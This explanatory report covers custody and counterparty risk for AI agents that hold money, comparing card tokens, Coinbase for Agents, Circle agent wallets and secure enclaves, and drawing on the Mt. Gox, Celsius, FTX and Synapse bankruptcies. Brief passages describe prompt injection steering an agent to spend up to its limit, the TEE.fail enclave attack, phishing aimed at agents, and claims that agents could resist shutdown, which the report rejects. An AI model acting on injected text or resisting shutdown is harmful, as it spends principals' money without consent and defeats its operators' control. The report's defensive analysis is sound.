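# Custody and counterparty failures facing AI agents that hold financial assets

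## How an AI agent comes to hold money, and who else can move it

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that plans and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Some agents now shop, trade stocks and cryptocurrency, and pay other programs for data. An agent acts for a principal, the person or company whose money is at stake, and relies on other parties to keep and move that money. Principals can lose it through a custody failure, in which whoever keeps the assets goes bankrupt, suffers a theft or can no longer reach them. They can also lose it when a counterparty, meaning anyone who owes them a payment or delivery, fails to provide it. Banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges have already failed customers in both ways, and most of the evidence comes from those cases. With an agent, software gives the order to pay, often faster than a person could follow.

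### Keys, wallets and the companies that keep them

A bank balance is an entry in the bank's records, which the bank changes when a customer with the right credentials asks. A cryptocurrency balance is an entry in a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. No company checks who is requesting a transfer. The network accepts a transfer if it has a valid digital signature. Making that signature requires a private key, a secret number that signs transfers from one address on the ledger, so anyone who can use the key can move the assets at that address.

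Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, describes this authority as a "bearer asset", which makes it more like cash than a password. Web services usually give programs access codes that the company can restrict to certain actions and later cancel. A plain private key has no such restrictions. Algithami adds that nobody can reverse a transfer once the blockchain has finalized it. Payment specialists call this point finality. Card payments and blockchain transfers differ greatly in what a payer can recover after paying.

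A wallet is the software or service that stores keys or account credentials and issues payments. The assets stay on the ledger or in a company's books. A hot wallet is permanently connected to the internet so that it can sign payments quickly, often with no person involved. An agent that makes blockchain payments at any hour needs a hot wallet, whether its principal or a company runs it.

Many people prefer not to look after keys, so they use a custodian, a company that keeps assets for others and controls the means of moving them. Cryptocurrency exchanges usually act as custodians. Their customers have a login and a claim on the company, and the legal strength of that claim depends on the contract and the country.

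A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds or moves assets by fixed rules, and a smart account is a blockchain account that such a program runs. The holder of a plain key can sign any transfer, whereas a smart account can reject one that breaks a rule. Algithami credits ERC-4337, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, with separating the power to authorize a transaction from ownership of a key.

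The other is the stablecoin, a token whose issuer tries to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar, by holding reserves. Most agents that use money on blockchains use stablecoins. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group, reports that the assets used with x402 and similar payment protocols are overwhelmingly stablecoins. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, started x402, which builds payment into ordinary web traffic. For example, when an agent requests a data set, the server answers with the web's old status code 402, "Payment Required", and payment instructions. The agent then pays and repeats the request.

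Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue the dollar stablecoins USDC and USDT, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. An agent with sole use of a key may therefore still be unable to move the tokens at its address.

### Which agents count as autonomous

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in agentic commerce, define an autonomous financial agent as a software system, powered by one or more large language models, with four properties:

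1. It maintains a persistent state that includes financial assets and payment instruments.
2. It plans and executes financial transactions independently.
3. It operates without a person's approval of each transaction.
4. It interacts with outside systems such as blockchains, payment networks, exchanges and other agents.

Mao and colleagues define "digital wallet" broadly, to include accounts at a custodian and delegated card credentials as well as cryptocurrency wallets. The third property in their definition excludes many current products, such as trading tools that wait for a person to confirm, which they call "co-pilot systems".

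They also grade autonomy on four levels. At Level 0, the agent only advises. At Level 1, it executes pre-approved types of transactions within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions. At Level 2, it acts across a broad range of transactions under a policy, with periodic review. At Level 3, people set only high-level goals and constraints. The scale is useful for judging how likely an agent is to make a bad payment, but much less useful for judging custody risk, because a bankrupt exchange locks up a co-pilot's balance just as it does a Level 3 agent's. Custody risk depends more on how the agent gets access to the money, and four arrangements for this are in use or under development.

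### A card token and a person's approval

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both keeps card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. It works with dots, OpenAI's agents that carry out web tasks for a user. It is currently available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

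*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an agent pays with a user's card. The user registers the card once. For each purchase, the user sees the order's contents, its cost and the card to be charged, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network issues a payment token only after this. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent pays with the token at the merchant's existing checkout, and the charge lands on the real card.

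Under this arrangement the agent holds no balance. PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, summarized OpenAI's help page in *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), reporting that the wallet takes US-issued credit cards and rejects debit and virtual cards. If this second-hand summary is right, each purchase draws on the card issuer's credit, so there is no stored money for a failing custodian to lose. According to the same summary, merchants handle refunds and cancellations, while card issuers handle disputes. The remaining risk is that a merchant charges the card and never delivers, which the usual card protections for eligible disputes partly cover.

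Constantin reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to stop approving each purchase and leave buying entirely to the agent, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Visa had already described parts of such a system in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, Visa's contribution includes card credentials that work only for one specific agent, real-time authorization and fraud monitoring, while the user sets spending caps and approval thresholds. Purchases without individual approval would move ChatGPT Wallet into the category that Mao and colleagues call autonomous, though the money would still be a bank's credit.

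### Permission to trade in an account at a custodian

On October 22, 2026, Coinbase announced that it was open for AI agents (Daodu, 2026, *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account*). The announcement was partly a relaunch of Coinbase for Agents, a product it had introduced in June. The agent gets no private key, and the money stays on the exchange except for one kind of small payment.

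The customer connects an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to Coinbase through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI assistants to outside services. The customer then logs in and chooses on an approval screen which portfolios the agent may use. The agent then sends orders, and Coinbase checks every request against the approval before acting on it.

Coinbase calls the result the agent's "own financial account", meaning an isolated portfolio inside the customer's account. The agent cannot spend money outside this portfolio, which protects the customer from the agent. The separation does not protect the customer if Coinbase fails, because Coinbase holds the money both inside and outside the portfolio. Isolated portfolios cover only spot cryptocurrency, meaning direct purchases and sales of coins. US futures are available only in the customer's default portfolio,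 so a customer who wants an agent to trade them has to give it access to that portfolio.

Under the terms current at the start of December 2026, Coinbase applies the customer's spending limits on its own servers, where neither a prompt nor the agent can change them. The product's tools cannot withdraw cash or cryptocurrency, except to make x402 payments of up to 5 USDC each to data providers in a catalog that Coinbase curates. These payments are irreversible once they settle. Because the 5 USDC cap applies to each payment, an agent could make many of them, though only to companies in the catalog. To cut the agent off, a customer must revoke the connection in the account's security settings, because deleting the chat does not remove the agent's access.

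Whether a person sees an order before it executes depends on which connection the customer chose. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026) distinguishes the official ChatGPT plugin, announced on November 17, from a custom connection. The plugin shows a confirmation card before the customer submits, changes or cancels an order. The custom connection supports trading without approval of each order, though in Coinbase's own tests of it, Claude previewed an order and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed it in one turn. The same Coinbase account, with the same custodian, can therefore be used with or without human approval of each order. Coinbase's disclaimer makes the user solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing whatever the agent does.

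### An agent wallet with enforced limits

In the third arrangement, the agent pays directly on a blockchain, and something other than the agent enforces the limits. Circle, the issuer of USDC, sells a version of this. According to Circle's *Agent Wallets* documentation, the principal pastes a setup prompt into the agent, which then fetches Circle's instructions from the web, installs a command-line tool, and creates and funds the wallet. The agent pays by issuing commands to the tool. Circle screens each transfer before it reaches the blockchain and blocks any that involve a sanctioned party.

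The private key exists as two shares, and signing requires both. This is a small case of threshold signing, in which several holders share the power to sign and a set number of them must take part. Circle states that the agent never sees the shares, that the user keeps custody and that Circle cannot move funds without the user's authorization. The principal can set daily or monthly limits in USDC and list the addresses the agent may or may not pay.

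Hiding the shares from an agent prevents it from leaking the key, even under prompt injection, which is text planted for the agent to read and treat as an instruction. The agent can still issue payment commands, so a manipulated agent can spend up to the limit.

Although Circle cannot spend the money alone, the user still depends on it, because both of the two key shares are required. If Circle stopped operating, the user would need some other way to recover the key. A user who holds USDC depends on Circle even more, because the same company runs the wallet service, screens the transfers and issues the token. The wallet also accepts other tokens, including ether, the Ethereum blockchain's own currency, but Circle names USDC as the primary asset for payments.

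A smart account can enforce the rules in place of a provider's servers. The rules are stored on the blockchain and still apply if the provider has an outage, but security then depends on the contract's code, where one flaw can expose the whole balance.

Coinbase has wallet tools of this general kind alongside its trading product. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Wallet MCP for AI-Agent Blockchain Transactions* (2026), from December 4, describes Coinbase Wallet MCP, a link through which agents can check holdings, start blockchain transactions and send funds. It is easy to confuse with Coinbase for Agents, but the exposures are quite different because Coinbase for Agents has no general withdrawal tool.

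### A key that only the agent's software can use

Some developers go further and give the agent's own software the power to sign transactions. Mao and colleagues cite OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, as an example of the agent as wallet holder, where the model controls private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. In the simplest setup, the key is a file on a server, and anyone who administers the server or breaks into it can copy the key and sign transactions with the copy.

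A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs code and keeps secrets out of reach of the machine's operator. It is meant to prevent other people from moving the agent's money. The operator loads the agent's signing code into the enclave, where the code generates a private key. The processor then issues an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running, and the principal checks it before sending money to the key's address. If the hardware and the code work as intended, only that code can sign transactions from the address.

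Allen and colleagues write that a principal must still trust the enclave's maker to have built it as promised and kept no copy of its secret key. The hardware may also be open to attack even when the cryptography is sound. They cite TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in October 2025 that breaks such enclaves by placing a device on the connection between processor and memory. The operator, whom the enclave should exclude, is well placed to try this because it has physical access to the server.

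The attestation identifies the code that ran but doesn't show that it is safe, so if an agent's code is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it contains a back door. If the key exists only inside the enclave, the money can be lost when the machine fails. Keeping a backup elsewhere reduces that risk but lets someone other than the agent move the funds, so the agent no longer has sole control.

### Who can move, freeze or lose the money

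The table sets out practical power only. Who owns the assets in law is a separate matter.

| Arrangement | Who can move the money | Who can freeze or stop it | Whose failure could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card token with approval (ChatGPT Wallet) | The cardholder, by approving a purchase; the agent only enters the token | The card issuer and network; the merchant can refuse the sale | A merchant that charges and does not deliver, subject to card disputes; the agent holds no balance |
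| Trading permission at a custodian (Coinbase for Agents) | The customer; Coinbase; the agent, by trading in approved portfolios and making small data payments | Coinbase; the issuer of any stablecoin in the account; the customer can revoke the agent's access | Coinbase; a stablecoin issuer; the agent itself, through bad trades |
| Agent wallet with limits (Circle Agent Wallets, smart accounts) | The principal; the agent, within the limits; Circle cannot do so alone | Circle, by blocking transfers; the token's issuer | Whoever loses a needed key share; the author of a faulty smart contract; the token's issuer |
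| Key in a secure enclave | The code in the enclave; anyone who breaks the enclave or holds a backup key | The token's issuer; the server's operator can halt the agent | The chip maker; the operator, if the machine dies without a backup; the author of the code; the token's issuer |

Stablecoin issuers appear in three of the four rows. Better key management doesn't remove the dependence on them, because a principal who moves USDC from an exchange to an enclave changes custodians but keeps the same issuer. Holding ether or bitcoin instead would remove the issuer but expose the holder to daily price changes.

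### Automation without independence

A wallet lets an AI agent trade and pay without a person approving each step, but the people who run the agent's servers can still switch it off. Promoters of agent wallets often claim that a wallet also makes an agent autonomous, able to earn, spend and "survive" by itself. Allen and colleagues include this claim among five misconceptions about AI and cryptocurrency. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Current agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but a wallet supplies neither kind. It supplies automation, which does not require a blockchain, as Coinbase's trading permissions and the card networks' plans both illustrate.

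Every arrangement above has an operator whose bankruptcy, error or dishonesty can cause the money to be lost or at least become inaccessible. An enclave prevents the operator from taking the money, but the operator can still stop the machine, which the principal needs to keep running.

Allen and colleagues do grant the promoters the weaker claim that blockchain payment systems can treat an agent's transfer exactly like a person's, while conventional commerce at present often does not. Constantin reported that United Airlines would block agents from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and that the broker Schwab and the bank JPMorgan were also blocking them. An agent paying in stablecoins avoids that kind of refusal by the payment network, but the issuer can still freeze its coins and a merchant can still decline to deal with it.

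### How much money agents hold or move

The available figures are poor, and they measure different things. The smallest comes closest to measuring payments between agents. Mao and colleagues cite over $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions on Virtuals, a platform for creating AI agents and trading shares in them. That figure comes from the proposers of ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for escrow between agents, who used it in March 2026 to argue that such commerce lacked protection. Nobody has audited it, and it covers only one platform.

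Another common figure is the number of online merchants that have integrated x402, which The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* put at over 10,000. A merchant can integrate a payment method without ever receiving a payment through it, so this figure indicates how widely agents could spend but not how much they actually spend.

The largest figure is a forecast in EMARKETER's *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT* that US online sales through AI platforms would pass $20 billion in 2026 and reach $144 billion within three years. That is several thousand times the Virtuals figure, mainly because it includes people who find a product with an AI tool and then pay for it themselves. EMARKETER said in the same piece that true agentic commerce was largely unavailable to consumers. ChatGPT Wallet launched five months later, but only US Pro subscribers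 can use it, out of the 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI reports.

Losses in a custodian's collapse would depend on the balance that agents control on the day it fails, and none of the three numbers measures that balance. Coinbase is in a position to know part of it, but Daodu found that the company had published no user counts for its agent service and had not yet reported any revenue from it.

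## When the custodian becomes insolvent

A custodian is insolvent when it cannot pay everything it owes, and customers usually find out when withdrawals stop. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company that ran the world's largest bitcoin exchange, shut its users out on February 25, 2014, and asked for court protection three days later (Tokyo District Court, 2015). Celsius, an American company that paid interest on cryptocurrency deposits, stopped withdrawals in June 2022. It filed for bankruptcy on July 13, according to the bankruptcy tracker ElevenFlo.

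Once a custodian files for bankruptcy in the United States, an "automatic stay" bars customers and other creditors from suing it for payment or seizing its assets. A trustee or a new management team works out what the custodian still holds. The court then decides which of those assets belong to customers and which belong to the bankruptcy estate, the pool that pays creditors. Customers file claims by a deadline, and the court sets a money value for each. Creditors usually vote on a plan for dividing the estate, and payments begin after the court approves it, often in installments.

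Withdrawing money before a custodian files for bankruptcy doesn't always protect it. US law lets a trustee recover many of the payments that an insolvent company made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed, because those payments left less for the other creditors. Even if an agent withdraws its principal's money within seconds of a bad rumor, the principal may still face a demand to return it.

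Most of the evidence about what customers get back comes from the collapses of Mt. Gox, Celsius, FTX and Synapse. FTX was an exchange based in the Bahamas, and Synapse was an American company that connected savings and payment apps to banks.

| Customers | Access ended | First main payout | Recovery so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox | February 2014 | July 2024, for bitcoin | About a fifth of the coins claimed, partly in cash |
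| Celsius, interest accounts | June 2022 | Early 2024 | 64.9% by August 2025, with another payout in February 2026 |
| Celsius, custody accounts | June 2022 | Mid-2023 | 72.5% under the main settlement |
| FTX.com | November 2022 | February 2025 | 105% of the claim's value in November 2022 |
| Synapse | May 2024 | Weeks or months later | Most of the $219 million that banks held, but not the missing money |

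### Owner or creditor

The most important ruling for customers is whether they own the assets or the custodian merely owes them money. Suppose a failed custodian holds assets worth 70 and owes 100 to customers and 50 to other creditors, such as lenders and suppliers.

If the 70 belongs to the customers, who are owed 100, they recover 70% and the other creditors get nothing from it. If it belongs to the company, the customers share it with the other creditors, who are owed 50, in proportion to their claims. Each creditor then recovers 70/150, or about 47%. The estate also pays its lawyers and administrators before its ordinary creditors. If their fees are 10, the pooled recovery falls to 60/150, or 40%.

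Some customers' ownership claims can also reduce what other customers recover. Suppose customers with balances totaling 20 can prove that they own a specific 20 of the 70. They recover everything, while the remaining creditors, who are owed 130, share the other 50 and recover 38%.

Customers are in the best position when the custodian segregates their assets, keeping them separate from its own in law and in its records. Many custodians pool customers' coins instead of giving each customer a separate blockchain address, and record each customer's share in a ledger. Such a pool can still be segregated from the custodian's own assets, but its customers share any shortfall and depend on the ledger being right.

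In August 2015 the Tokyo District Court dismissed a lawsuit by a customer of the bankrupt exchange Mt. Gox, who had sued the trustee for his balance of about 459 bitcoin. The customer relied on a Japanese rule that keeps other people's property out of a bankruptcy estate. The court held that under Japan's Civil Code a person can own only a tangible thing, meaning one that occupies space, which bitcoin does not. The customer argued that exclusive control through a private key should be enough. The judges answered that this test would also make patents and other rights objects of ownership, while the Code keeps such rights separate from ownership.

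*English translation of the Mt Gox judgment* (Gullifer, Hara and Mooney, 2019) called the decision highly significant because few courts anywhere had ruled on bitcoin as property or on the position of an exchange's clients. Other courts have since reached the opposite conclusion. In the 2020 case of Cryptopia, a failed New Zealand exchange, the country's High Court held that the coins were property and that the exchange had kept them in trust for its customers.

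### Two kinds of account at Celsius

Who owns the assets in a customer's account can depend on a contract the customer accepted with a click, as the Celsius bankruptcy shows. When Celsius filed, it had about 600,000 interest-bearing "Earn" accounts holding cryptocurrency worth roughly $4.2 billion. Judge Martin Glenn of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York ruled on who owned that cryptocurrency in January 2023, in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Ownership of Earn Account Assets*.

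Under Celsius's terms of use, customers who earned interest through its Earn accounts granted the company "all right and title" to their coins, including the right to pledge, lend or sell them. The terms also warned that in a bankruptcy customers might have no rights beyond those of a creditor. Many customers argued that the chief executive, Alex Mashinsky, had repeatedly told them the coins remained theirs. Judge Glenn found the written terms unambiguous, so Mashinsky's statements could not change what they meant. The company's uncontradicted evidence showed that 99.86% of Earn customers had accepted version 6 of the terms or a later one. As a group they were therefore unsecured creditors, though individual customers could still argue that they had never made a valid contract.

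The ruling also covered stablecoins, which customers had deposited as a stand-in for dollars. Glenn let Celsius sell about $18 million of them to help pay the bankruptcy's running costs and professional fees.

Celsius also had custody accounts, which paid no interest and whose terms left ownership with the customer, but even these customers had to wait and bargain. David Gerard's *Celsius hearing, December 7* describes a December 2022 hearing at which a lawyer argued that returning disputed coins early would take them from Earn customers who might have an equal right to them. Glenn wanted people who clearly owned their assets to get them back at once, and told the lawyers to work out what Celsius could return. Coins that customers had moved from Earn into custody shortly before the filing were harder to return than coins deposited directly into custody, because the estate could try to reclaim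 the transferred coins.

A settlement in March 2023 resolved most of this. Blockworks' *Celsius To Return 72% of Crypto to Custody Account Holders* reported that customers could take 72.5% of their assets in two equal payments, the first due by June 11. The American Bankruptcy Institute noted that customers who opted in were freed from any claims by Celsius over those assets.

Earn customers waited longer. Coinspeaker's *Celsius Network Begins Next Round of $220 Million Creditor Payment* (2025) put their cumulative recovery at 64.9% after the third payout, in August 2025. That percentage is based on the dollar value of their coins in July 2022, before prices rose, whereas the 72.5% for custody customers is a share of the coins themselves, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A fourth payout of $344.4 million followed in February 2026. According to Stretto, which handles the claims,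 about $257 million of it came from settling a lawsuit against Tether over collateral, and $9.4 million from claims that other creditors had forfeited. By July 31, 2026, ElevenFlo reports, Celsius had distributed $3.47 billion of the $3.51 billion then eligible.

### Synapse and the missing ledger

Synapse's customers lost money even though they had a good claim to own it. They used apps such as Yotta, a savings service, and few had heard of Synapse. Partner banks held their cash in pooled accounts, and Synapse's ledger was supposed to show how much belonged to each person.

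Synapse filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024. According to the court-appointed trustee's June report, published by the law firm Cravath (2024), banks had lost access to Synapse's systems, had reason to think its ledger was inaccurate, and had found unexpected shortfalls in the pooled accounts. The banks paused payments because they could not tell whose money they would be paying out, or to whom. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, later alleged that Synapse had failed to keep adequate records of where the funds were.

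Estimates of the Synapse shortfall vary. The CFPB put it at $60 million to $90 million, while Fortune (2025) gave the trustee's estimate of as much as $95 million. Fintech Business Weekly noted that early court filings implied a much smaller gap of $46 million, the difference between the $265 million customers should have had and the $219 million in the banks. Splitting the $219 million proportionally would have returned roughly 70% to 83% of each customer's balance, depending on the estimate. Payouts were not proportional because the money sat at several banks, each with its own shortfall and reconciliation. PYMNTS's *Frozen Funds Still Unresolved as Synapse Bankruptcy Nears Conclusion* reports that the banks paid out the vast majority of what they held, but that many customers still did not receive their full balances.

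Federal deposit insurance did not cover the gap because it pays only when a bank fails, and no bank had failed. The CFPB fined Synapse's estate $1. American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims* explains that the agency had to do this before it could compensate customers from a fund of penalties paid by other companies. It later allotted them $46 million, according to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*. Customers of the next failed intermediary cannot count on similar compensation.

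### The price on the filing date

A bankruptcy court has to compare claims for bitcoin, dollars and unpaid rent, so it converts them all into one currency at prices from one date. US law uses the date of the filing. The rule stops creditors' shares from changing with every market move, but customers with coin claims miss any later rise in price. If a coin's price rises sixfold, a customer who receives 100% of a claim can buy back only a sixth of the coins.

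This rule would have produced an absurd result in the Mt. Gox bankruptcy. The company had reported 850,000 bitcoin missing, but its chief executive, Mark Karpelès, then found about 200,000 of them in an old file. The bankruptcy valued each coin at $483. By December 2017, bitcoin had risen to about $20,000, and the estate was worth $4.4 billion against claims of about $430 million. *Mt. Gox and the Surprising Redemption of Bitcoin's Biggest Villain* (Wieczner, 2018) explains that most of the surplus would have gone to the shareholders, and Karpelès owned 88% of the shares.

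In June 2018 the court granted creditors' petition for a different procedure, called civil rehabilitation, which allowed customers to receive bitcoin itself (Wieczner, 2018, *$1 Billion Bitcoins Lost in Mt. Gox Hack to Be Returned*). The new procedure still gave each coin a fixed value, about 749,000 yen instead of the earlier 50,000. But that value was used only to calculate each creditor's share, which the trustee would then convert back into coins, according to a guide by WizSec (2021), a group that had investigated the theft.

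After a small base payment, creditors could take 21% of their remaining claim early or wait for an estimated 23.6% at most. WizSec expected about 30% of each payment to arrive as cash, because the trustee had sold some coins. A customer with a large claim would get roughly 0.15 bitcoin for each one lost, plus some cash. Bitcoin was trading at around $60,000 when these payments began in July 2024, so 0.15 bitcoin was worth about eighteen times as much as a whole bitcoin in 2014. People who had left yen or dollars at Mt. Gox got their full 2014 balance and about 26% in damages for delay. They recovered a far larger share of their claims than the bitcoin holders but ended up much worse off.

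FTX customers had no such escape. The estate valued their holdings at prices from November 11, 2022, when FTX's own collapse had helped depress the market. Unlike Celsius's terms, FTX's terms had promised that customers kept title to their coins, but that title was of little use because FTX no longer had most of the coins. Customers lost about $8 billion, according to the criminal case against FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

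Fortune (2023) reported that FTX's new managers were still warning in October 2023 that customers would not be repaid in full. Since then, the assets they recovered have risen in value while the claims have stayed fixed. FTX's American and Bahamian estates also agreed to pool their assets so that FTX.com customers would recover the same share wherever they claimed, according to PwC's *FTX Digital Markets Ltd. (In Official Liquidation)*. Finance Magnates' *After Returning Billions Last Year, FTX Starts Another Creditor Payout Round* reported that the fourth payout, on March 31, 2026, brought FTX.com customers' total recovery to 96% of their claims. Coin360 reported that the fifth, in July, would bring it to 105%. The excess over 100% is interest, which the Bahamian liquidators' guidance, PwC's *FTX Digital*, sets at 9% a year from the date of the collapse, so more interest was still outstanding.

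The FTX estate valued each bitcoin at about $16,900, so a customer with ten bitcoin had a claim of $169,000, and a 105% payout would be about $177,000. When FTX's first payouts went out in February 2025, bitcoin's price was roughly $95,000, so that sum would have bought fewer than two bitcoin. A customer with $169,000 in stablecoins would have had the same claim and come out ahead in dollars, but only after more than two years without the money. Agents that make payments mostly hold stablecoins, so delay is usually a greater danger to them than the valuation date.

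### What the law gives customers now

In the United States, state law mainly determines who owns assets held at a custodian. Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with small variations, was written for shares held through brokers, but a custodian and its customer can agree to treat cryptocurrency as a "financial asset" under Article 8. The custodian's ordinary creditors then generally cannot claim the coins, and customers share them in proportion to their balances, as in the 70% case above. A lender to whom the custodian has pledged the coins may still have priority over the customers. Coinbase added an Article 8 clause to its retail agreement in 2022, though courts have had little occasion to apply such clauses to cryptocurrency.

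A newer part of the code, Article 12, deals directly with digital assets. Most states have adopted it, including New York in December 2025. Under it, someone who buys a coin in good faith, gains control of it and has no notice of another person's claim generally owns it outright. This protects an agent that buys coins from strangers, but it also means that a customer whose custodian has wrongly sold their coins usually cannot get them back from the buyer.

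The GENIUS Act, the federal stablecoin law of July 2025, takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Issuers must back their tokens fully with cash and other safe, short-term assets, and if an issuer fails, token holders have first claim on those reserves. Custodians that the Act covers must treat customers' stablecoins as the customers' property and keep them separate from their own assets, although they may pool different customers' tokens. Customers rank ahead of the custodian's other creditors for those tokens. None of these protections apply to bitcoin or ether. The Act also exempts companies that only supply hardware or software for people to keep their own tokens, which could include some providers of agent wallets.

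In the European Union, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires custodians to keep clients' coins separate from their own, so that the custodian's creditors have no claim on them, and forbids custodians to use clients' coins for their own account. A custodian must also compensate clients for coins or keys lost through its own fault, up to the coins' market value at the time. The transition period for firms already operating under older national rules ended on July 1, 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *MiCA's Transition Period Is Over; What It Means for European Crypto Users* (2026). National courts still run the insolvency, so the speed of repayment will differ by country.

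The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 establishes only that a digital thing can be personal property even though it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim against someone. That removes the kind of objection that defeated the Mt. Gox customer in Tokyo. The Act does not settle whether a particular custodian holds coins in trust for its customers or owes them a debt, which will still depend largely on the contract.

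These laws better protect customers who leave assets in custody. They would have done much less for Celsius's Earn customers, who had in effect lent their coins to the company. None of the laws can replace coins that a custodian has already lost.

### When an agent was using the money

All four collapses happened before AI agents held much money, so their lessons for agents have to be inferred. An agent that trades or pays from an exchange account keeps its working capital there, so a freeze could leave it unable to pay for something it has already ordered, even if the money is in one of Coinbase's isolated portfolios. The principal would still owe suppliers, lenders and trading partners whatever the agent had committed to.

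Trading positions make this worse. An agent might own ten ether at one exchange and have sold futures on ten ether at another, so that a gain on one side cancels a loss on the other. Suppose the first exchange fails when ether is at $3,000, and the price then rises to $4,000. The futures lose $10,000, which the principal must pay in cash. The coins would normally have gained the same amount, but the bankruptcy claim stays at $30,000, so a position that had almost no price risk loses $10,000, before counting any shortfall at the failed exchange.

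An agent might also be slow to notice that its custodian is insolvent. Wieczner reported that blockchain analysis later showed Mt. Gox had lost all its bitcoin by mid-2013, about eight months before it admitted the loss. It kept accepting deposits and showing customers their balances. Its website still displayed the Tokyo plaintiff's 459 bitcoin after the bankruptcy had begun, and software that relied on the exchange for its balance would have treated those coins as available to spend. A delayed or refused withdrawal is a better warning, and a cautious principal could set an agent to stop making new commitments after one.

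An agent told to earn a return on idle cash might also create a legal problem by moving the cash into an interest account and accepting the terms with a click, as nearly all of Celsius's customers did. If those terms transfer ownership of the cash, the agent's principal becomes a creditor rather than an owner without having read them.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so when a custodian fails, the claim belongs to the agent's principal, who must prove their identity to collect. FTX customers had to pass identity checks, file tax forms and open an account with an approved payment company. According to AskFuzz, an automated news service summarizing CoinDesk's reporting, they had to start by March 1, 2025, and finish by June 1, and FTX's estate has rejected hundreds of thousands of claims that failed the identity checks.

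Inattention has cost Mt. Gox customers money too. WizSec counted about 82,500 accounts, holding some 90,000 bitcoin in total, whose owners had filed claims in neither the bankruptcy nor the rehabilitation. In October 2026 the trustee extended the repayment deadline by another year, to October 31, 2027, partly because many creditors had still not completed the paperwork (EconoTimes, *Mt. Gox Pushes Creditor Repayment Deadline to Oct. 31, 2027*, 2026). Someone who funds an agent and then stops watching it could easily miss such deadlines, particularly if the agent has spread small balances over many services.

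An agent could still help, for instance by saving account statements somewhere other than with the custodian, which would have been valuable when Synapse failed. Letting it handle the claim itself is riskier. The FTX Recovery Trust, which makes FTX's payouts, warns claimants about phishing emails and imitation websites, and says it will never ask them to connect their wallets. An agent that reads the principal's mail and can sign payments is an obvious target for these scams.

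## Prime brokers, lenders and margin

The bankruptcy of a company that holds a client's assets does more damage when the company has also lent the client money. Hedge funds, private investment funds that often trade with borrowed money, accept this risk when they use a prime broker. The prime broker keeps a fund's securities, settles its trades, and lends it cash to buy more. It also lends the fund shares to sell short, which is a bet that their price will fall. The securities in the account are collateral for these loans. The fund's own stake in its positions is its margin, and if losses reduce the margin, the broker demands more or sells the collateral.

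Using one firm for custody, lending and trading is cheaper, because the broker can see that one position offsets another and will lend more against the two together. But a fund whose prime broker fails loses its assets, its credit and its means of trading at once. Leaving early is also harder than closing a bank account, because the broker won't release the collateral until the fund repays its loan or finds a new lender.

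Few AI agents have a prime broker, but an agent with a margin or futures account at a cryptocurrency exchange depends on the exchange in much the same way. The exchange holds the collateral, sets the margin requirements and usually runs the market.

### How a broker reuses a client's collateral

Rehypothecation is a broker's reuse of a client's collateral for its own borrowing or lending. It usually goes as follows:

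1. The client signs a prime brokerage agreement. According to Aitken and Singh (2009), in *Deleveraging After Lehman*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, these agreements include a blanket consent to reuse unless they state otherwise.
2. The client buys securities, partly with the broker's money, and leaves them with the broker as collateral.
3. The broker pledges the securities to a bank for a loan of its own, or lends them to another client who wants to sell them short.
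4. The bank may pledge them again to someone else.
5. When the client repays the loan, the broker must return securities of the same type and value, though not the original ones.

If the broker fails after step 3, the bank can keep the securities it received. Singh (2017) explains in *Collateral Reuse and Balance Sheet Space* that the client is then in the same legal position as if it had transferred ownership to the broker, and has very little recourse.

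Brokers reuse clients' securities because it is a cheap way to finance their loans to clients, who get cheaper loans in return. US rules limit this reuse to 140% of what the client owes, but British law sets no such limit. Kramer Levin's *Client Asset Protection at Prime Brokers Under US and UK Rules* notes that a broker who takes title to the collateral may use it freely, subject to any limits in the contract.

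Suppose a client has securities worth 100 and a loan of 40, so its equity is 60. The broker reuses as much of the securities as it can and then fails, and unsecured creditors recover 30% of their claims.

| | US cap of 140% | No cap |
|---|---|---|
| Securities the broker reuses | 56 | 100 |
| Securities still in the client's account | 44 | 0 |
| Client's claim for reused securities, minus the loan of 40 | 16 | 60 |
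| Payment on that claim at 30% | 4.8 | 18 |
| What the client ends with | 48.8 | 18 |
| Loss from equity of 60 | 11.2 | 42 |

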